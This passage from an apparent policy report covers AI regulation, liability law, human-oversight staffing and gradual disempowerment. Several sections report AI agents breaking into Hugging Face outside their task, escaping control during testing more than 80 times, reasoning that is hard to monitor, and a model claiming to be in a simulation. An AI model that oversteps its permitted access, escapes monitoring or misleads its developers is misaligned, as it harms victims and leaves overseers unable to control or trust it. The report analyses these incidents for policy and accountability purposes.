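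Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it some reason to want a judge involved before an emergency order is issued, since a Commerce Secretary could misuse the power against a company the government disliked. FRONTIER also provides for judicial review, but only after the order. This timing matters when a danger is imminent, because a court case could easily take longer than an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone at the company had recognised the danger. A short order followed by rapid review seems the better balance, though it leaves a developer exposed to an unjustified shutdown for a few weeks.

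**State law.** Both proposals would mostly displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but leave child-safety laws in place. FRONTIER's supporters want one national standard for developers. The drawback is that states could no longer respond if the federal rules proved too weak. This drawback is greater under Anthropic's draft, which would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen them. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company told Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's critics think its October draft falls short of that.

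Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, which matter a great deal for models that developers use internally. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a company spokesperson defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

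By early December 2026 neither proposal had become law, and no federal legislation had displaced the state rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists FRONTIER as pending before a House committee. AI safety advocates in both parties and some conservatives oppose overriding state law, which the Republican congressman Chip Roy called a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the bill would have overridden state laws for three years. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after November's midterm elections, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue for now but thought the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

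### International declarations

National rules leave developers in other countries free to cut oversight, so some governments have sought common commitments. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Alerts could help other developers look for the same failure in their own models. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it.

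Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He can't bind any government, so a framework that covered the leading developers would need the agreement of the United States and China.

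## Liability and proof after harm

Regulators and monitors will miss some dangers, and the people harmed may then go to court. Liability law decides who has to pay them. It can also prevent harm, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to avoid them. But a court must establish what went wrong and who should have stopped it, which is difficult if nobody can explain what the AI system did.

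### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Most American injury claims rest on negligence, which Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* defines as a failure to take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate a harm. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the damage. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show carelessness, so someone who keeps a tiger has to pay if it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was.

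Product liability applies to companies that make or sell defective products. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

| Defect | What is wrong | Difficulty with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | One item departs from its design | Copies normally have identical weights, so this will be rare |
| Design | The whole product line is unsafe | The victim may have to show that a different design would have prevented the harm |
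| Warning | The instructions leave out a danger | The developer may never have seen the failure before |

Strict liability applies most clearly to manufacturing defects. For design defects, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that influential guidance for American judges moved in 1998 to a "risk-utility" test, which is closer to negligence. So a victim usually has to propose a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. With a language model, that might mean showing that different training would have prevented the failure. Outsiders couldn't even establish why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, because they had no versions of the model to compare.

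### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Since a precaution rarely removes the whole risk, economists usually state the rule in terms of how far it reduces the probability. A precaution is due if:

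*B* < (reduction in *P*) × *L*

Suppose better monitoring would cost a developer $10 million and cut the chance of a $5 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The monitoring would reduce the expected loss by 0.005 × $5 billion = $25 million, so a developer that refuses to pay for it is negligent.

The precaution breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points. A shipowner can estimate such figures from many voyages, but a developer may be releasing a model unlike any before it, and tests don't reliably predict behaviour in real use. One expert might tell the court that the monitoring would have cut the risk by 1 point, worth $50 million, while another might say 0.01 points, worth $500,000.

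A judge who thought the first expert had a 40% chance of being right could take a weighted average of the two estimates. That gives a reduction of 0.406 points, worth $20.3 million, so the developer should have bought the monitoring. But a jury that asks only which expert is more likely to be right will choose the second. The victim, who has the burden of proof, then loses, even though the precaution was worth twice its cost on the available evidence.

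The formula works better when the precaution is cheap. OpenAI says its existing monitors would have caught the attack on Hugging Face early, but as Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the company wasn't running them. If running the monitors would have cost $50,000 and a break-in costs $50 million, they would have been worthwhile if they cut the risk of one by more than 0.1 percentage points. A court can conclude that the risk was at least that high without knowing its exact size.

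The victim must also prove causation. Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard that would have stopped 40% of break-ins. No single victim can show that it would more likely than not have stopped theirs, so the developer might never pay for any of the damage it could have prevented. Some courts award partial compensation for a lost chance, but mostly in medical cases.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

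In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over some actions of learning machines to deserve blame for them. We usually hold people responsible for a machine if they knew enough about what it would do and could control it. But a machine that learns may follow rules that its makers never wrote and its operators can't predict.

Madeleine Clare Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) describes how the nearest human may take the blame when an AI system causes harm, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

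In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had turned off the car's emergency brake, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the safety driver, who had been watching a video on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but her job was the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge had warned people do badly.

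The same problems take a different form when an outsider misuses a system that works:

| | Malfunction | Misuse by a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Why blame may fall on nobody | No person intended or foresaw the harmful act | The attacker intended it, but may be anonymous or abroad |
| Who may take too much blame | The employee who approved the system's output | The employee whose password the attacker stole |
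| What the developer may argue | It couldn't have predicted this behaviour | A criminal's choice caused the harm, not the model |

The espionage campaign that used Claude Code, for example, left no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the operators chose the targets. But the victims would have struggled to collect damages from people they couldn't bring to court. A victim who sued the developer instead would have to show that the developer should have expected such attacks and could reasonably have stopped them.

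Criminal law is particularly ill-suited to malfunctions. Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Prosecuting the company doesn't remove the difficulty. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that American and English law both generally look for a human with a guilty mind whose acts the law can attribute to the company.

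Civil courts can avoid some of this by ignoring what the machine intended. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) proposes holding the people and organisations that use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. This answers much of Matthias's argument, because under strict liability a tiger's owner is responsible for an attack even without foreseeing that particular attack. It doesn't settle which organisation should pay. The think tank interface points out that when neither the developer nor the user intended or reasonably foresaw a harm, it can be hard to hold either accountable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the essential gaps in liability for agents mainly concern model developers.

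### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and the earlier rules still apply to older products. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software used over the internet, and AI systems among the products the Directive covers. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

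The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider how a system's ability to keep learning after its sale affects its safety.

Suppose an AI controller for a home battery overcharges it and starts a fire. The family's claim might go like this:

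1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as the fire report and a record of the charging.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
3. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the controller was defective. It does the same if the family shows an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of a safety law meant to prevent this kind of damage.
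4. If the manufacturer discloses everything but the technology is too complex for the family to prove its case without excessive difficulty, the court can still presume a defect, a causal link or both. The family must first show that what it wants the court to presume is likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

These steps reduce the advantage a company gains from an unreadable system. A developer that kept poor records would have trouble with the fifth step, because it would have little evidence to rebut a presumption. A breach of safety law may also help a victim's case, but for high-risk AI much of this depends on AI Act duties that the EU has postponed until December 2027 or later.

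Opacity can still help the manufacturer. Under the "development risk" defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. The developer of a language model could argue that nobody can yet find such defects in the model's weights. The victim could reply that ordinary testing would have revealed the dangerous behaviour, even if nobody could trace its cause. Member states may remove the defence for some kinds of product.

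Under the Directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. For example, if a hacker causes harm through a badly secured home robot, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the hacker.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. The rules exclude property used only for work and data used professionally. Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't have used the Directive against OpenAI. A job applicant rejected by a biased system couldn't use it either, unless the rejection also caused damage that the Directive covers.

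In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and did so later that year. Critics thought the proposal unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. Without it, the rejected applicant and the hacked company depend mainly on each country's own law, and the applicant may have to prove how a system they have never seen reached its decision.

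### Evidence from the agents themselves

A court order for disclosure is of limited use if the records explain nothing. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argued in November 2026 that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers therefore must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. They describe the attack on Hugging Face as a "conspiracy" by OpenAI's agents. If those agents had reasoned inside their neural networks instead of in text, computer logs would still have shown which systems they entered, but much less about whether they knew they were acting outside their task.

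A year earlier, O'Keefe and Winter had helped to write *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse illegal orders. At present, the law imposes duties on persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so, because no law applies to it. The group would therefore place legal duties directly on agents without making them legal persons.

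An AI agent's legal duties could help a court judge the people behind it, even though the agent has no money to pay damages and punishment may not deter it. The court could ask whether the agent did something that would have been illegal for a human, and then whether the developer had taken enough care to prevent it. This approach needs good evidence of what the agent had worked out, because many offences depend on what the offender knew. It would be harder to use if models stopped reasoning in readable text.

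Readable text can also mislead a court, just as Claude Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation misled Anthropic at first. The company could correct its view by experiment only because it still had the model. After the attack on Hugging Face, the outside investigators couldn't question the main model involved. According to their report, which Henry quotes, OpenAI's researchers couldn't either.

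*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that current state laws make developers report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A useful rule would require them to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, and the full record of its actions. Storing the model is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on an ordinary hard drive. Security and privacy are more serious problems, because the company would be keeping a dangerous model and possibly its customers' private messages.

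### Two lawsuits in California

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators the details.

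OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He said the company took misalignment seriously and would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

California's case relies on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as safety, and on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under either theory, the state can focus on what OpenAI's managers knew and chose to do, without explaining why the model attacked. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If California can prove this, Matthias's gap largely closes, because the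 company would have foreseen the type of harm, though not the exact act.

Using a company's warnings against it may lead other companies to publish less. Mandatory incident reports, such as those under SB 53, limit how much they can withhold.

The size of any fine would depend on how the court counted violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one, so 80 incidents counted once each would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. A court order to change how the company tests models could matter far more than the fine.

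Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, brought a broader case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) alleges that the companies don't fully understand their "black boxes" and know of no reliable way to control them.

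Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but that association wanted to end one insurer's policy, while the nonprofits want to end a whole line of research.

The nonprofits also rely on executives' forecasts, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". The Hand formula depends on how much a precaution would change the probability of harm. Amodei's figure covers AI as a whole and doesn't show how much the danger would fall if five companies stopped while developers elsewhere continued. The forecast is therefore weak support for such a sweeping order, though the court may still find particular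 practices unlawful.

### Strict liability and its limits

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) that AI companies should be liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. He has compared developing advanced AI to keeping wild animals and would apply strict liability to it. The developer, rather than a court, would then have to decide whether $10 million of monitoring was worthwhile, and developers usually know more about their models than a jury could learn.

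American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even with reasonable care. Training the most capable models might qualify, but using a chatbot is too common. California's allegations don't fit this category well. If the attack on Hugging Face happened because OpenAI left its monitors off, reasonable care might have prevented it, and negligence law would be enough. The case for strict liability is stronger for failures that careful developers can't prevent.

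Strict liability might discourage useful research, because a developer would pay for all the harm its models cause but receive only part of the benefit to society. Weil's supporters can reply that without liability, victims subsidise the developer. The objection is stronger for misuse, because a developer that paid for every crime committed with its model might refuse access to honest security researchers. It would probably be better to make developers liable for misuse only when they lacked reasonable safeguards.

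Victims would still have to prove causation, and no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. A precaution that cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves society $1 billion on average, but saves the developer only $50 million. If the precaution costs $100 million, the developer will do better financially without it.

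In 2024 Weil proposed addressing this with punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. If a smaller accident revealed a risk of catastrophe, the developer would pay extra for the disaster that might have happened. For example, a practice might carry a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic loss is $100 million a year. Because the smaller accident happens on average once a century, courts would have to add $10 billion to each award to cover that loss.

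This again requires the estimate that strict liability was supposed to avoid. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the right addition is $1 billion instead of $10 billion. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and $10 billion is a hundred times the compensation. Legislators could probably do more than judges, for instance by charging developers for risky practices before any accident happens.

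### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims of moderately large accidents receive something. It could also reward care, but only if the insurer can verify it. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 billion claim, and half are careless, with a 1% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each about $5.5 million a year just to cover expected claims. A careless developer that spent $3 million on becoming careful would get no discount. If the insurer could tell, the developer's premium would fall from $10 million to $1 million, which would more than cover the $3 million.

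Insurers would therefore want audits, incident records and access to monitoring data, and could require them sooner than a legislature could. But they may not be able to cover the worst cases at any price. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's November share filing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

Nuclear insurance offers a partial model for AI liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a shared fund. The two layers provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that level. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch each other's safety, since each would pay for the others' accidents. There are about 90 American reactors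 but only a handful of leading AI developers, so the pool would be much smaller unless each developer paid far more. A cap would also leave the public to bear any losses above it in a catastrophe.

### Safe harbours for audited developers

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it meets agreed standards. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers a defence against injury and property claims if an approved private body had certified their models. Supporters argue that clear standards are fairer than letting a jury decide years later what reasonable care required. Protection would also encourage developers to open their systems to auditors.

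The main objection to shielding certified developers from liability is that a certificate may be wrong. Developers may choose lenient auditors, and a model that passes its tests may behave differently in use. With complete immunity, developers would have little reason to fix dangers that an audit missed, and victims would bear the resulting losses.

A narrower safe harbour could protect an audited developer from punitive damages but still require it to compensate victims. Under another version, courts would presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The developer should lose either protection if it hid evidence from the auditor or failed to keep the records needed to investigate an accident. Otherwise, a developer could pass its audit, lose the logs and leave the victim without the evidence needed to rebut the presumption.

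## Social policy for keeping people in charge

Regulators and courts both depend on people who can tell when an AI system is wrong. Someone has to train these people, give them enough time and protect their authority to say no. Few institutions have tested ways of doing this with AI, so much of the evidence comes from older kinds of work, such as flying aircraft and reading cervical smears.

### Practice without AI

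The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, proposes that people who work with AI should regularly practise without it, as pilots practise flying by hand. Employers would have to provide time for this rather than rely on workers to find it themselves. The practice is meant to preserve the skill people need to review the AI's work.

The evidence that regular practice without automation preserves people's skills is only suggestive. Recent practice predicted how well airline pilots flew by hand, but colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results on whether doctors who use AI lose skill. It is also unclear how many hours of practice a reviewer of AI-written code or contracts would need.

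Practising without AI can make patients' care worse. If AI raises the share of colonoscopies that find a growth by 8 percentage points, and doctors switch it off for one examination in ten, the overall share falls by 0.8 points. Practising on old cases avoids this. A radiologist can read scans from a few years ago without affecting anyone's care, and because the hospital already knows how those patients fared, it also learns how well its staff do without AI.

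### Testing reviewers and limiting their workload

Training courses and warnings have not prevented automation bias, but programmers caught more silent defects after they saw the results of their earlier work. Certification for overseers should therefore depend on finding known errors rather than attending a course.

American law already regulates one job of this kind. Cytotechnologists search cervical smears under a microscope for rare abnormal cells. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid staff by the slide and let them read far too many. Congress responded the following year, and federal rules now have three relevant parts:

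- Nobody may read more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. A slide counts as half if a machine has picked out the areas to look at and the reader examines only those.
- The laboratory must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that its readers judged normal.
- Each reader must pass a test every year.

At the maximum rate, a person reading smears has 4.8 minutes for each full slide. Under the same limit of 100 a day, the bank that gave one employee 2,000 AI recommendations a day would need 20 employees to review them. The right limit for loans would differ, but the smear rules show that a legislature can set one.

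The yearly test is a weaker safeguard than it looks because it normally has only ten slides, with a pass mark of 90%. If every slide counted equally, a reader with 95% accuracy would pass 91% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy would pass 38% of the time. The real scoring helps by penalising dangerous mistakes more heavily. Rechecking a share of everyday work gives a laboratory far more evidence than the test does.

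Research on nursing also supports limits on workload. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2002) studied surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals and found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days. Hospitals with more nurses may be better in other ways, and nurses do much more than catch errors, so we can't infer from the study how many AI decisions one person should review.

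### Decisions reserved for professionals

Some laws forbid AI to make certain decisions. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may use AI for paperwork, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients in their place. Since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional in California may deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may still use AI to help review requests.

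These laws keep a named person responsible, who can lose their licence. They may also preserve jobs in which people learn to make such decisions. But the responsible person can sign off on a decision without properly reviewing it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. Cigna disputed the report and described the software as a simple tool for speeding up payment. A doctor had formally made every decision, so a law like California's also needs a rule about time or evidence.

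Reserving a decision for humans can also deprive people of help. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, people with depression improved more than people on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations for safety, so the result doesn't justify unsupervised chatbots. But many people who can't afford a therapist are choosing between a chatbot and nothing. If AI becomes more accurate than professionals, the case for reserving a decision will depend less on accuracy and more on a patient's right to be heard.

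### Who pays the evaluators

Public money can support evaluators who don't depend on the developers they examine. Britain gave the body that became UK AISI an initial £100 million in 2023.

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that central payment alone would have worked.

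The FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose their evaluators, though only from licensed ones. Better funding would not solve everything, because nobody can directly measure how a model will behave next year the way an inspector can remeasure smoke from a chimney. Evaluators also need access to the models, as well as people who understand them. According to the World Economic Forum article, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates.

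### Where future reviewers come from

All these measures assume a supply of experienced people. Junior staff have traditionally gained that experience by doing simple, easily checked work, which is also the easiest work to hand to AI. A firm that replaces its junior staff saves money at once, but the resulting shortage of senior staff appears years later and may affect other firms.

Suppose a profession hires 100 beginners a year. Half of them become senior after 10 years and then work for another 25, so the profession has 1,250 senior members. If hiring drops to 80 a year, that number doesn't change for the first decade. It falls to 1,150 over the next decade and eventually settles at 1,000. If the profession waits until it notices the decline to hire more beginners, they will take ten years to become senior. The profession may need fewer seniors if AI gets better at reviewing, or more if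 AI produces much more work to review.

Hiring may already be falling in the jobs most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The paper found no comparable gap among older workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

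Two details fit the worry about training. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from young people leaving. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. The paper suggests that AI substitutes for the written-down knowledge graduates bring, but complements the judgement people acquire on the job.

The cause is still disputed. Google economists blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But they also found that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller effect. They describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline.

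Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). This suggests a weak job market for young people generally. Both findings could be true if Canadian firms have adopted AI differently, but the Canadian result is a good reason not to treat the 19% as the effect of AI.

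Mathematics may face a shortage of mathematicians even if universities keep hiring, because young researchers are losing interest in staying. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected getting an academic post to be harder.

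DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) adds that more than half of the respondents who used AI in their research disliked using it. Over 60% nevertheless paid for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month. Many seem to have paid because they feared falling behind colleagues who used it, much as firms cut review to keep up with rivals.

The survey is weaker evidence of a dying field than Romero (2026) suggests in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. The questionnaire began in one department and spread to nearly 60 universities, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it, and respondents who reported a lower chance of staying hadn't necessarily decided to leave. On the other hand, nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, and answers given after that might have been gloomier.

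Payroll records count jobs and the survey measures expectations, but neither directly shows whether more errors are getting past reviewers. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who trained with routine junior work and people who trained without it, and test how well each group catches mistakes.

Universities and employers can change how they train people without waiting for that study. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that mathematicians learn both with and without AI, and that universities judge them more by talks, oral examinations and collaborative work than by papers alone. A student can submit an AI-written proof without understanding it, but would struggle to defend it to an examiner for an hour. These methods take a lot of senior people's time, which is a reason to start while there are still enough senior people to do this.

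### Gradual disempowerment

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this need without any system ever seizing power. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more jobs, including management and government.
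2. Organisations that keep people in those jobs lose ground to organisations that don't. Leaders who want to keep people involved either give in or lose their positions.
3. People lose bargaining power. A strike threatens nobody if AI does the work, and a state that taxes AI companies depends less on its citizens' wages.
4. Losses in one area weaken people in others. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit AI, while AI-written media make the change seem natural.

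Each decision along the way might look sensible, and a person might formally approve it.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to look after their people. The paper overstates its case by saying that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia's government provides generously for its citizens but gives them little say. Norway also has great oil wealth, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil, which supports the paper's advice to act early. However, a government funded by the paper's proposed tax on the tokens that AI models process would depend on AI companies instead of workers.

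Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers track how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and politics. They suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support people's participation. Faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individual citizens could help people keep up. They also call for research on how to align whole institutions, not just single models, with human interests. Most of these limits would reduce economic growth in the country that adopted them, so they would be hard to sustain without agreements between countries.

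Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic argument unconvincing. Even if nobody earns wages, people will own companies, land and shares, and AI can invest on their behalf. Governments can also tax any income AI receives. He expects extreme inequality, but he doesn't expect everyone to lose power, because a few dozen leaders of states and companies would have the motive and the means to prevent it. If AI is well aligned, they could ask it whether they are about to lose control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

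A defender of the argument can reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. The analogy is limited because English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over his powers and was executed.

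Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This depends on being able to verify that the AI is aligned, which nobody can yet do reliably. Davidson's stronger point is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but people can only respond if they still have some leverage when the problem becomes obvious.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, the sociologist Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of society sliding towards disaster include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out serious opposition. People organise against technologies they fear, and this can slow or reverse a trend. Data centres had become an issue in major American political races by the autumn of 2026, which supports his argument. But people who oppose data centres because of their noise and power use may not oppose AI assistants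 they find convenient.

*Who's in Charge* (2026) offers some early evidence about individual users. The study searched real chatbot conversations for signs that AI was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. It doesn't count all deference as harmful, since following good advice can serve a person's own goals. It can show whether chatbots weaken some users' judgement, but not whether governments are becoming less responsive to citizens.

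Even if Davidson is right, most people would lose influence, because human control of AI would mean control by a few owners.

### The case for slowing down

Training a generation of reviewers takes longer than training a new model, so some people want to slow AI development until institutions catch up. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that by the autumn of 2026 leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but that President Trump objected that it would give China an advantage.

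A pause on new models would leave existing ones in use, so society would lose only the improvements, though those could be large. Better models might speed up medical research and prove more software secure, and patients who die during a pause can't benefit from a cure that arrives after it.

The economist Charles Jones compared such benefits with the risk of extinction in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk and *v* the value people place on a year of life, measured in years of their consumption. Society should continue as long as:

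*g* > *δv*

Jones starts with *v* = 6. The risk is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption a year, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so *v* rises. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | When society should stop | Total risk of extinction by then |
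|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | After 40 years | 33% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | After about 4.5 years | 4% |

The same growth and danger can therefore justify 40 years of AI or fewer than five, depending on how much people value getting richer. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would greatly lengthen their lives.

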